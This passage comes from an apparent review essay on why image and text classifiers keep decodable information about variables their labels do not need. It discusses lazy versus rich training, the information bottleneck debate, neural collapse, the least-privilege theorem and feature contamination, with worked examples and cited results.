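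If training is lazy, a probe should score about the same on the trained and untrained networks for every variable, including the target. If training is rich, the target should become easier to decode, and variables that the task does not need may become harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen's networks fell between these extremes: the target became easier to decode, but the other properties could still be decoded.

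Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) produced both regimes in one small network by changing only the scale of its starting weights (*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*). The network received pictures of a blurred blob, along with extra inputs that signalled which of two contexts applied. It had to classify the blob by its horizontal position in one context and by its vertical position in the other.

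With large starting weights (a scale of 3.0), the hidden layer kept both coordinates in both contexts, laid out much as in the input. We would expect this from random layers, because a random projection onto many units roughly preserves the distances between inputs. With small starting weights (0.01), the network strongly attenuated the coordinate that was irrelevant in the current context. The large-weight ("lazy") network learned up to ten times faster, but the small-weight ("rich") network was more robust to noise in the pictures.

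Each coordinate was the target in one of the contexts, so the experiment is not a pure test of non-target variables. But it shows that the same architecture, trained on the same task, can preserve or suppress a variable depending on how training starts. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the learning rate and the output layer's weights as other influences. It also argues that the division into lazy and rich is too coarse, because networks that learn quite different features can all count as rich.

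### The information bottleneck dispute

Many trained classifiers retain variables that are independent of the label. This would be hard to explain if networks generally discarded whatever the label does not require, as a well-known theory predicts.

The theory treats a good representation T of the input X as one that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where Y is the label and β sets the importance of predicting it. The first term is low when the representation reveals little about the input, and the second is high when it reveals a lot about the label. Ordinary training does not include the first term. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that networks reduce it anyway.

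Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks of up to seven hidden layers on inputs of 12 binary digits. The 4,096 possible inputs fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group, so a representation needed at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information to predict the label. The units used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins.

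Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. In a second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random sample of examples. They believed compression was largely why deep networks could avoid overfitting.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; updated from a 2018 conference paper) reproduced the result, then changed the activation function from tanh to ReLU, which most modern image networks use. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, with a different method of estimating information.

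They explained the difference with a single hidden unit that computes tanh(wx) from an input x. As the weight w grows from a small value, the outputs spread over more of the 30 bins, and the estimated information rises. When w becomes very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs land in the two end bins and the estimate falls to about one bit. But tanh(wx) still has a different value for every x, so only the binning loses information. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as w grows.

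Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness from the updates by computing each one from all the training examples at once. The tanh networks compressed just as before, so the randomness was not the cause either. Some networks also compressed while overfitting, and others generalised well without compressing.

One experiment relevant to non-target variables used a deep network without activation functions. Each input had 100 numbers. The label depended on 30 of them, plus some noise, and the other 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input rose during training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant numbers rose at first and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore suppress irrelevant variables while its total information about the input grows, so the total is a poor guide to how much the network encodes about any one of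 them.

To get a finite answer, Saxe and colleagues calculated the information as if the hidden units had noise of a fixed size, which the real network did not have. The fall shows that the irrelevant numbers came to have a smaller effect on the hidden layer relative to that noise, but a probe might still have been able to read them.

Later studies have found compression in some networks but have not established a general law. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found it using estimators that adjust to each network's activity. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the theory, lists several more positive results. In one, ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits compressed information only with weight decay. We would expect this if the loss leaves irrelevant information in place and the separate weight decay penalty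 removes it.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports compression with all five activation functions tested, whereas the original measure showed it only with tanh. However, the paper's measure is based on how much the input features reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately, so a fall in it does not establish that a network has discarded irrelevant variables.

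Many of the earlier measurements were also unreliable. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) studies networks whose units are either on or off, which makes the mutual information finite. Even then, estimates from 10,000 images are reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. In a wider layer, nearly every image produces its own pattern of on and off units, so the estimate approaches log₂ N for N images, regardless of the true value. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes a similar problem in ReLU networks with layers of only 25 or 50 units.

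Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks and measured information about the input only in their narrow layers. Most lost at least a quarter of their peak information by the end of training. Losing information went with better accuracy in some tasks and architectures and worse accuracy in others, with rank correlations between information and accuracy ranging from −0.76 to 0.86.

In one network trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended up with only slightly more than 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information about the image. That is just enough to identify the digit, so the layer must have lost almost all other details, such as slant. Training can therefore erase non-target variables, at least from a layer of ten on-off units.

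Large image networks do not seem to discard much more than random ones do. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, examined 13 trained convolutional networks one layer at a time. They used a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch that a layer receives from the layer's output, then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and repeated the test. The score was R², the share of the patch's variation that the decoder recovered:

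| Network | Training data | Average R² with trained weights minus random weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | −0.103 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | −0.043 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | −0.029 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.003 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | +0.006 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | +0.039 |

In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than untrained layers did, but usually only slightly less. Architecture mattered more than training. Layers with enough units to hold the variation in their input preserved almost all of it at any depth, and narrower layers lost more.

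Training may have changed a layer even when the difference is near zero, because opposing effects can cancel out. In ResNet-50, giving random weights the directions of the trained ones raised R² by 0.035, while matching how often the trained units were active lowered it by 0.022. The test also covers one layer at a time, so small losses could accumulate over many layers. R² mostly reflects the largest variations in a patch, so a subtle variable could vanish with little effect on the score.

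### Neural collapse

The strongest reason to expect non-target variables to disappear from the last layer is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly, the last-layer representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point. A common measure is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how representations vary within a class, and Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. Multiplying by Σ_B⁺ divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each direction where the averages differ, and Tr adds up the results. NC1 approaches zero as the classes collapse.

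If collapse were complete, every training image of a square would have exactly the same representation at that layer, so no probe, however complex, could tell red squares from blue ones. Because the representation would contain only the label, a probe could predict a label-orthogonal variable no better than by always guessing its most common value, and any other variable only as well as the fundamental leakage allows. Earlier layers could still contain all of these variables.

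A low NC1 does not guarantee that collapse has erased a variable. In network B, shape does not vary within a class, and colour does not vary between the class averages. Multiplying by Σ_B⁺ removes every direction in which the class averages are equal, so NC1 is exactly zero even though a probe reads colour perfectly. To check whether collapse has erased a variable, a researcher should probe for it or measure within-class variance in all directions.

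Collapse is also incomplete in practice. Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that the classes in a type of three-layer network are nearly collapsed when the loss and its gradient are small. How close they are to full collapse depends on how small the loss and gradient are, so a network that stops training at a small but positive loss can keep some variation within each class.

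A probe can read a variable even when the representations vary very little with it. Suppose the last layer represents shape as +0.5 or −0.5 in one direction and colour as +0.0005 or −0.0005 in another. The gap between red and blue is a thousandth of the gap between squares and triangles, and colour has a millionth of shape's variance. A plot of the representations would show only two dots, one for each shape. If random variation in the colour direction has a standard deviation of 0.0001, each colour's average is five standard deviations from the midpoint. A probe that multiplies the colour value by 10,000 gets about +5 for red and −5 for blue, and is wrong about three times in ten million.

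How well a probe can read colour therefore depends on the size of the colour difference relative to other variation in the same direction, not on its size relative to shape. If the random variation had a standard deviation of 0.001, the probe would be right only 69 per cent of the time.

A penalty on the probe's weights could also stop the probe from detecting colour, unless the researcher first rescales each direction to the same variance. The network's own answers would hardly depend on such a small signal. With a last-layer weight of 2 on colour, changing red to blue would shift a score by 0.002.

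### Ten classes trained as five

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found structure of this kind in real networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after merging the classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. The merged labels therefore did not distinguish an airplane from a dog.

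Early in training, the last-layer representations began to form ten clusters, one for each original class. After the network classified all the training images correctly, the ten clusters drew together into five, as neural collapse predicts. But within each of the five, the two original classes still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

To measure how much of the original classes remained, Yang and colleagues tried to recover them without using the original labels:

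1. Within each merged label, they reduced the training images' representations to two dimensions and split them into two clusters with a standard algorithm.
2. They treated the resulting ten clusters as if they were class labels and trained a linear classifier to predict them from the full representations.
3. They tested this classifier on new photographs. Because the clusters had no names, they tried every way of matching them to the original classes and kept the best.

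The classifier identified the original class of over 93 per cent of the test photographs, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the representation had contained only the five merged labels, the classifier could have identified at most 50 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse extends beyond the training examples, so the representations may have varied more on these test photographs than they did in training.

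The experiment shows that a non-target variable can remain readable despite apparent collapse. But the original classes subdivide the training labels, as species subdivide families, so learning them can help with the task. The result is therefore weaker evidence about variables that are independent of the label and don't help with the task, such as colour in a shape classifier.

The result also depends on the classes and the network. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural groups, such as aquatic mammals. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the groups, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses and trains. When the groups were chosen at random, the network separated their members much better. On the merged CIFAR-10 labels, DenseNet, another convolutional network, also preserved the original classes, but VGG did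 not. The learning rate and weight decay affected how clear the structure was.

### Variables that become easier to read

If training only leaves information in place, a variable should never be more decodable after training than before it. Colour in the shape classifiers generally fits this prediction, as does contrast in the late layers of VGG-16. The starting representation and incomplete suppression are enough to explain why these variables remain decodable, without assuming that the network learned anything about them.

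Information that was already readable before training can also account for part of a probe's score. In the chest X-ray comparison described earlier, random layers were enough to produce well over half of the race probe's advantage over chance, so training of some kind only has to explain the rest.

The explanation fails for variables that training makes easier to read, such as an object's position in a cluttered scene, the number of objects in a realistic scene, and scene depth in the transformer trained on ImageNet categories.

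The original classes in the merged CIFAR-10 experiment almost certainly belong in this group too. If a linear classifier could identify 93 per cent of the photographs from random layers, training a ResNet-18 on all ten labels would have added almost nothing. The network trained on merged labels probably learned to separate airplanes from dogs because it had to recognise both. They share little that distinguishes them from the other eight classes, so the network needed features for each even though it gave them the same label.

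## Does the variable help to predict the label?

A variable can be independent of the label and still be necessary to predict it. Suppose a network has to tell whether a card shows a 6 or a 9, and half the photographs of each digit are upside down. A line under each digit shows which way up the card is. Orientation alone doesn't help predict the digit, because both digits are equally common either way up. Shape alone doesn't help either, because an inverted 6 looks like a 9. The network can classify every card correctly only by using both, even though its labels don't record orientation.

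The second explanation is that non-target variables help the classifier to predict the label. The classifier may estimate such a variable as a step towards the label, or the variable may affect how likely each label is.

### Pose as a step towards recognition

A chair looks very different from the side and from above, so a classifier may need to work out an object's pose before it can name the object. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, built a mathematical model of this idea. In their model, each image is a template for a category c in a pose g, plus random noise. The classifier chooses

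ĉ = argmax_c max_g [ log p(image | c, g) + log p(c, g) ]

For each category, a classifier can find the pose that best fits the image, then pick the category with the best fit. Patel and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, this calculation has the same steps as a convolutional network. Comparing templates with the image at every position is a convolution, and keeping the best match across positions is max-pooling, a standard operation in image networks.

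A network that works this way computes the pose but does not have to keep it. Suppose an image shows a square on the left, and its match scores are 0.9 for "square, left", 0.1 for "square, right", 0.6 for "triangle, left" and 0.1 for "triangle, right". These four scores are enough to determine the position. After taking the best match for each shape, the network has only 0.9 for square and 0.6 for triangle, which are the same scores it would get for a square on the right. Patel and colleagues need a second pass down through the layers to recover the pose, and ordinary classifiers do not have one.

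Real pooling layers cover small regions, so position would disappear gradually. If this account is right, pose should be readable in the middle of a network and fade towards the output. The account fits the six-layer network, in which position kept getting easier to decode, less well than it fits the deep networks in which non-target properties faded in the later layers.

Networks can learn to estimate pose from category labels alone if their design gives them a way to use it. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) added a module that calculates a shift, rotation and rescaling for each image and applies them before the rest of the network classifies it. They trained the network on handwritten digits that were randomly rotated, moved and resized. The module reduced the share of digits misclassified by a convolutional network from 0.8 to 0.5 per cent. For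 a fully connected network, which has no built-in way to handle shifts, it reduced the error from 5.2 to 0.8 per cent.

The module's output describes the digit's pose, and the network learned to produce it from the classification loss alone. But the ordinary convolutional network was already 99.2 per cent accurate without the module, so explicit pose estimation helps but is not essential. The recurrent networks described earlier are better evidence that a network without such a module uses location, because false signals about an object's location reduced their accuracy.

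There is also evidence that keeping pose information can hurt recognition. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs for networks that report both an object's category and the viewpoint it is seen from. One design shared its convolutional layers between the two tasks, and the other used a separate network for each. Sharing should help if estimating the viewpoint helps a network to recognise the object. On combinations of category and viewpoint that had appeared in training, the shared design was equal or slightly better. On new combinations, such as a familiar car from an angle at which the network had never seen it, the separate networks were much better. This held for five architectures, and doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap.

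The networks that did best on new combinations of category and viewpoint had more units that responded to one category from any angle, or to one angle for any category. Madan and colleagues found that this specialisation increased from layer to layer, so a separate category network could still have estimated viewpoint in its earlier layers and then discarded it. Their training sets also left out some combinations, so viewpoint partly predicted category in training but was misleading for the new combinations. The results therefore give reason to expect good classifiers to discard viewpoint by the last layers, but they do not show that viewpoint plays no part in recognition.

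### When the label is uncertain

Annotators often disagree about the right label, and a network trained with cross-entropy has to predict how often they will choose each one. Suppose a network learns to label faces as smiling or not smiling. Half the faces have a slight smile and half have a broad one. Annotators label a face as smiling with probability 0.6 if the smile is slight and 0.95 if it is broad.

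A network that ignores intensity can do no better than to give every face the average probability, 0.775. Its expected loss is then

−0.775 log 0.775 − 0.225 log 0.225 = 0.533

A network that distinguishes slight smiles from broad ones can output 0.6 and 0.95, which lowers its expected loss to 0.436. Both networks classify every face as "smiling" and match the annotators' labels 77.5 per cent of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference. To output the right probabilities, the last layer needs a score (the log-odds of "smiling") of 0.41 for slight smiles and 2.94 for broad ones. Because the layer is linear, the representations of slight and broad smiles must differ along some direction, and a linear probe can recover the intensity.

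In this example, intensity correlates with the label. Suppose we add an equal number of frowning faces, and annotators label slight frowns as smiling with probability 0.4 and strong frowns with probability 0.05. Intensity is now label-orthogonal, because annotators call half of the slight expressions and half of the strong ones smiles. Like the level in Sevetlidis's experiment with uncertain labels, it still helps to predict the label, lowering the best possible loss from 0.533 to 0.436. The four scores are now −2.94, −0.41, 0.41 and 2.94, with the strong expressions at both ends. A standard linear probe for intensity on this score alone would therefore do no better than chance, although a nonlinear probe could be right every time. Uncertain labels guarantee that an optimal network encodes intensity, but not that a linear probe can find it.

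This reasoning applies to the expected loss over all possible faces, but a large network can also lower its training loss by memorising which faces the annotators happened to label as smiling. It then no longer needs the right probabilities.

Facial-expression software already treats a classifier's confidence as a measure of intensity. FACET, a commercial program, reports the base-10 logarithm of the odds that an expert would call a face joyful. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* uses this number as the intensity of a smile. On the same scale, the slight and broad smiles in the example would score 0.18 and 1.28. *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* uses a simpler classifier, trained only to separate smiles from non-smiles, and takes a face's distance from the boundary as the smile's intensity. It notes that other researchers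 had found this method less effective than training on graded labels.

*Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* tested FACET on expressions at 31 levels of intensity. For happy faces, intensity accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in FACET's score. We would expect this if FACET learned from yes-or-no labels, but the result would be no evidence for the argument if its training labels also graded intensity.

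### Recovering hidden variables from many categories

With more categories, uncertain labels can force a network to encode more variables. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved this for an idealised dataset. A list of hidden variables z, such as size and position, determines each image. Each category c has a typical value v_c, and its members scatter around that value with a concentration κ, so the categories overlap. If the categories are equally common, then

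log [ p(c | z) / p(c′ | z) ] = κ (v_c − v_c′) · z

In the network, the same quantity is the difference between two scores, which is a linear function of the representation. At the lowest possible loss, the network's value must equal the true value for every pair of categories, so each pair gives a linear equation connecting the representation to the hidden variables. With enough categories that differ in enough directions, these equations determine all the variables, and a linear probe can recover them.

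C categories give at most C − 1 independent equations, so a network trained on ImageNet's thousand categories could in principle need to encode hundreds of variables. Networks trained on two categories, such as Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers, need only one number in their last layer, so this argument cannot explain why that layer also encodes race or identity.

Zhou and Klindt prove a more general version in *Complete or Sparse* that makes the limit explicit. The best representation has the form

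h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where Az contains the combinations of variables that change the label probabilities, and ν(z) is anything that the last layer ignores. The loss places no constraint on ν(z). In their simulations, the labels depended on fewer combinations than there were hidden variables, and an ordinary linear decoder recovered only a corresponding fraction of the variation in those variables. (A decoder that exploited the fact that most of the variables were zero at any one time recovered nearly all of it.)

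Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data with 100 categories. A linear probe recovered 99.8 per cent of the variance when there were five hidden variables, and 82.1 per cent when there were 20. When they made the categories tighter by raising κ from 10 to 50, recovery of the five variables fell to 65.5 per cent. This fits the argument, since tighter categories overlap less and leave less uncertainty about the label.

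They also trained networks to name the object in standard collections of simple images, then used linear probes to predict other properties. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true values:

| Collection and property | Pixels | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
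| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI 3D photographs, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Every property was easier to read from the networks than from the pixels, but the table includes no untrained networks, so it does not show how much training contributed. The theorem also does not predict some of these results. In dSprites, each shape appears equally often at every position, and moving a shape does not change its label. Position therefore has no effect on the probability of the label and belongs in ν(z), the part that the loss does not constrain.

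Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in their tests on real photographs. They probed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and an image transformer for properties that people had annotated, such as whether an object's texture or shape was unusual. They could decode most of these properties above chance from the trained networks. They could also decode a few, such as whether the picture was unusually dark or bright, from the untrained networks or the pixels.

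### Many tasks with the same hidden variables

Training on several tasks can have the same effect as training on many categories. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) describes recurrent networks that received noisy information about a point on a plane. Each task was to report which side of a particular line the point was on. The networks were not trained to report the point's coordinates, but as the number of tasks grew, a linear decoder could read the coordinates more accurately, even in parts of the plane that were absent from the decoder's training data. Knowing which side of a line the point is on gives information about its position in one direction, and combining this information for lines at different angles narrows down its location.

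In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) derived the representation that best lets a linear classifier learn new tasks with shared latent structure. It places independent variables in perpendicular directions. It gives little variance to variables that rarely affect the answer when there are few training examples, and more when there are many, because the classifier then has enough data to learn when those variables matter. A network trained on one narrow task has no obvious reason to reach this ideal. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) raises the possibility that an ordinary network instead keeps only the few factors relevant to its current task.

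### Networks trained on distance, position and rotation

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that learned categories. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues reversed the test by training networks on spatial properties and probing them for category. They used a 3D graphics program to make 1.3 million images of 548 objects in 117 categories, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained separate networks to estimate the object's distance, its horizontal and vertical position, or its rotation.

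In ResNet-18s trained on any of the three, a linear probe could usually identify the object's category much better than in untrained networks. It did about as well as in networks trained on the categories themselves through the early and middle layers, and fell behind only in the late layers.

Xie and colleagues then compared networks trained on images from all 117 categories with networks trained on the same number of images from one category, and tested both on images from all 117. The networks trained on more varied images encoded category better in their middle layers, although category was never a label. Position gave a similar result when they compared training on objects at random positions with training on objects always in the centre. However, in networks trained to name categories, varying the position made it easier to decode in the middle layers but harder in the last two. This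 resembles the pattern that Patel and colleagues' model predicts, with position readable during the calculation and discarded before the answer.

These experiments do not show that the networks encoded category because it helped to predict the label. Training on more varied images may simply produce more varied features. A network trained on only one kind of object may lack the features to tell other kinds apart, whether or not category would have been useful.

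There is some evidence for usefulness in a comparison with primates. Xie and colleagues scored ResNet-50s on how well their activations predicted recordings from monkeys' visual areas, and how well their last hidden layer reproduced primates' performance in naming objects:

| Training target | Number of outputs | Match to recordings | Match to naming behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
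| Position | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| None (random weights) | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |

All the trained networks matched the recordings about equally well, but those trained on rotation matched naming behaviour better than those trained on distance or position. The rotation networks also matched naming behaviour better as they improved at their own task (a correlation of 0.74), but the distance and position networks did not. Xie and colleagues point out that an object's rotation is defined relative to a standard view of that object, so a network has to recognise the object to know how far it has turned. In ResNet-18s, however, the rotation and distance networks matched naming behaviour almost equally well, at 0.118 and 0.109.

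They found it harder to explain why networks trained on position encoded category. The way they measured position may be part of why the networks did so. They recorded it in the units of the 3D scene, so an object that appears at the edge of the picture is further to the side if it is further away. A network therefore needs the distance to work out the position, and it can estimate distance partly from how large the object looks. They had scaled every object to the same length, but a long, thin object looks small when it points towards the camera. Identifying the object's shape would help the network to correct for this. Training on position in pixels would test this explanation, because distance would then matter much less.

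### The least-privilege theorem

The arguments so far concern particular variables or the best possible network. Stadler and colleagues proved a result about any useful representation, however the network learned it. It is named after a principle in computer security that a program should have access only to what it needs for its job. They define the utility of a representation Z for predicting a label Y as

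utility = log₂ ( Pr[Y = Ŷ(Z)] / Pr[Y = Ŷ] )

where Ŷ(Z) is the best guess at the label from the representation and Ŷ is the best guess without it. If two labels are equally common and the representation yields the right one 90 per cent of the time, the utility is log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. For any other attribute S of the input,

leakage = log₂ ( Pr[S = Ŝ(Z, Y)] / Pr[S = Ŝ(Y)] )

The denominator is the fundamental leakage described earlier, so this formula counts only what the representation reveals beyond the label.

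The theorem assumes that every label has a non-zero probability for every input. Under that assumption, for any bound γ, a representation with utility above γ must also have leakage above γ for at least one attribute. If a representation gives 90 per cent accuracy on two equally common labels, someone who has it can guess some attribute correctly at least 1.8 times as often as someone who has only the label.

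The proof starts with a guesser who does not know the label. The label is itself something to guess about the input, so the utility cannot exceed the leakage of the most exposed attribute, which is

log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

Here P(z | x) is the probability that input x produces representation z. If the guesser learns the label, the maximum covers only the inputs that could have that label. By assumption, that is every input, so the sum stays the same. Knowing the label therefore does not reduce the worst-case leakage, and the utility cannot exceed that leakage.

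The theorem does not guarantee that a network will encode race, age or any other attribute that people care about. The most exposed attribute in the proof is close to the identity of the input, such as which photograph in the collection the network received. Being 1.8 times as likely to pick the right photograph out of a million poses little privacy risk.

The leakage that the theorem guarantees can also come entirely from the network's prediction. In a network without randomness, each possible representation z contributes 1 to the sum, so the worst-case leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible representations. A representation that contains only the predicted class, "smiling" or "not smiling", has two possible values and so leaks one bit. If an annotator labels a face "not smiling" but the network predicts "smiling", the prediction reveals something about the face that the label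 does not.

It also does not apply when the input fully determines the label, as in the networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained to name shapes. A representation that contains only the correct label then has full utility and leaks nothing beyond the label. Such a representation exists, but the proof does not imply that training will find it.

Stadler and colleagues' experiments are more informative about recognisable attributes. They trained small convolutional networks on about 8,400 photographs of faces, each to predict one of 12 attributes, such as smiling, and tried to infer the others from the last hidden layer. For every training label, the leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded the network's utility. For example, a network trained on smiling made it easier to infer whether annotators had labelled the person as White. They did not test untrained networks, so the leakage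 may reflect attributes that were already easy to infer from the photographs.

### Variables that do not help

Usefulness cannot explain why a network encodes a variable that would not improve its predictions. The random c in Ravichander and colleagues' strings was irrelevant to the answer, as was colour in the shape classifiers. Song and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on faces of only one race, so distinguishing races could not have lowered the loss. These variables may have been readable before training.

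The chest X-ray comparison described earlier is harder to explain in either way. Race was easier to decode from a network trained on diseases than from one with random weights, but it was about as easy to decode from a network trained on everyday ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet network was not trained to predict diseases, so race could not have helped it to do so.

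## Does gradient descent produce the variable as a by-product?

The first two explanations don't account for the chest X-ray result, in which training on everyday photographs made race easier to decode. The third explanation is that training itself builds up features with no bearing on the label. Two theoretical results seem to support it, one about the steps that gradient descent takes and one about the network that perfect training would produce.

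### Feature contamination

Image classifiers often fail on pictures whose style or setting differs from that of the training images. The usual explanation is that the network relied on something that correlated with the label only in the training data. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds another possible explanation by proving that a network can also learn features that never correlated with the label.

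In their model, each input x is a sum of features, which are directions at right angles to one another:

x = Σ_core y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ_background zⱼ mⱼ

The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The vector mⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is its strength, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the label. A core feature points in opposite directions for the two classes, while a background feature points the same way for both. The core features determine the label completely, so a classifier doesn't need the background features.

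The network has one hidden layer and outputs the score

h(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ · x)

where wₖ holds the weights of unit k. Each aₖ is a small positive or negative number, chosen at random and then fixed. Training lowers the hinge loss, max(1 − y h(x), 0), which is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

When an example has not reached that point, gradient descent changes the weights of each active unit in proportion to aₖ y x. Along a background feature, this change is aₖ y zⱼ. If aₖ is positive, examples from class +1 therefore raise the unit's weight on the feature, and examples from class −1 lower it. The average change is proportional to

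P(+1) P(active | +1) μⱼ − P(−1) P(active | −1) μⱼ

where μⱼ is the average strength of the feature. This assumes that most examples still have a positive loss, and that no single background feature has much effect on whether the unit is active.

Suppose the unit is active on 90 per cent of class +1 and 10 per cent of class −1, and the background feature has an average strength of 0.5. The change is then

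0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.2

For a core feature of the same average strength, the two terms add instead of subtracting, which gives 0.25, so the useless feature gains weight four-fifths as fast as the useful one. A unit with negative aₖ that is active mostly on class −1 also gains weight on the background at the same rate.

A linear network has no ReLU, so every unit contributes to the score on every input. Both probabilities are then 1, and the change is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

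Zhang and colleagues proved four theorems about this model, which hold with high probability when there are many features:

- After enough training, a fixed share of the units are active on almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other.
- In these units, the total weight on background features grows to about the same size as the total weight on core features, up to logarithmic factors.
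- The network's loss approaches zero on data like the training data, but stays substantial if the background strengths become negative.
- In a linear network, the weight on each background feature stays about as small as it was at the start.

The first three theorems hold even with a small amount of weight decay. The units become selective because the core features push each unit towards the class it helps to identify, which amplifies any small bias towards that class in its random starting weights.

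The background features help the network produce larger scores during training, although they carry no information about the label. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change lowers the loss, and here more weight on the background raises the scores of examples that the unit already helps to classify. A constant input could raise them in the same way, because the increase depends on the feature's average strength.

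### What can a probe read from a contaminated layer?

A very small network shows what contamination does to a representation. Let the core part of the input be s, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label, and let a single background feature have strength b, between 0 and 1. After training, the hidden layer contains two units:

p = ReLU(s + b)

q = ReLU(−s + b)

The score is p − q. For class +1, p is 1 + b and q is 0. For class −1, p is 0 and q is 1 + b. The sum p + q is always 1 + b, so a linear probe can recover b exactly, even though b is label-orthogonal.

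The score is 1 + b or −(1 + b), so the background also affects the output. If b falls to −1, both units output zero and the network cannot classify the input, as in the theorem about shifted data. Network B, the earlier example, encodes colour but gives it zero weight. Contamination instead predicts that the network uses the variable, at least in the sense that intervening on it changes the scores.

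The argument depends on the feature having a non-zero average. If colour is a single feature, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and both are equally common, then μⱼ and the average change are both zero. Developers usually subtract the average from the pixels before training, which removes some non-zero averages at the input. However, the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the features that later layers receive will often have positive averages.

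Even when weight accumulates on several background features, a probe may not be able to separate them. Suppose there are two, with strengths b₁ and b₂, and the units compute ReLU(s + (b₁ + b₂)/2) and ReLU(−s + (b₁ + b₂)/2). A probe can recover b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ or b₂ alone. For example, two inputs of the same class have the same representation if one has strengths 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has strengths 0.1 and 0.9.

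This matters for properties with several possible values. We could describe colour by two features, redness and blueness, with values 1 and 0 for a red image and 0 and 1 for a blue one. Both features average 0.5, so they gain weight at the same rate. They sum to 1 for every image, so this weight adds the same amount whatever the colour. Under either description, contamination does not make red and blue easier to tell apart.

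A real layer starts with random weights that differ between units, and these differences may let a probe separate the features. An untrained layer has the same kind of differences, so separation that relies on them is not evidence of learning. The theorem about accumulated weight concerns the total over all background features, and does not imply that any one of them becomes easier to decode.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a related result for data in which each class contains several clusters. Gradient descent moves the weights of each unit that supports a class close to a weighted sum of all that class's cluster centres. If the centres are at right angles, the unit responds almost equally to each cluster. The network classifies new examples correctly, but the learned weights do little to distinguish clusters within a class. Real networks can still separate such clusters, as the ResNet-18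 trained on merged CIFAR-10 labels did with airplanes and dogs, which shared a label.

### Evidence from larger networks

Zhang and colleagues first checked the theory in simulations with 32 core and 32 background features. Weight accumulated on the background features in a ReLU network but not in a linear one. It also accumulated with three other activation functions, in simulations where both layers had trainable constants and the label depended nonlinearly on the core features. A trainable constant could have raised the scores in place of the background, so this result suggests that contamination does not depend on the network lacking one.

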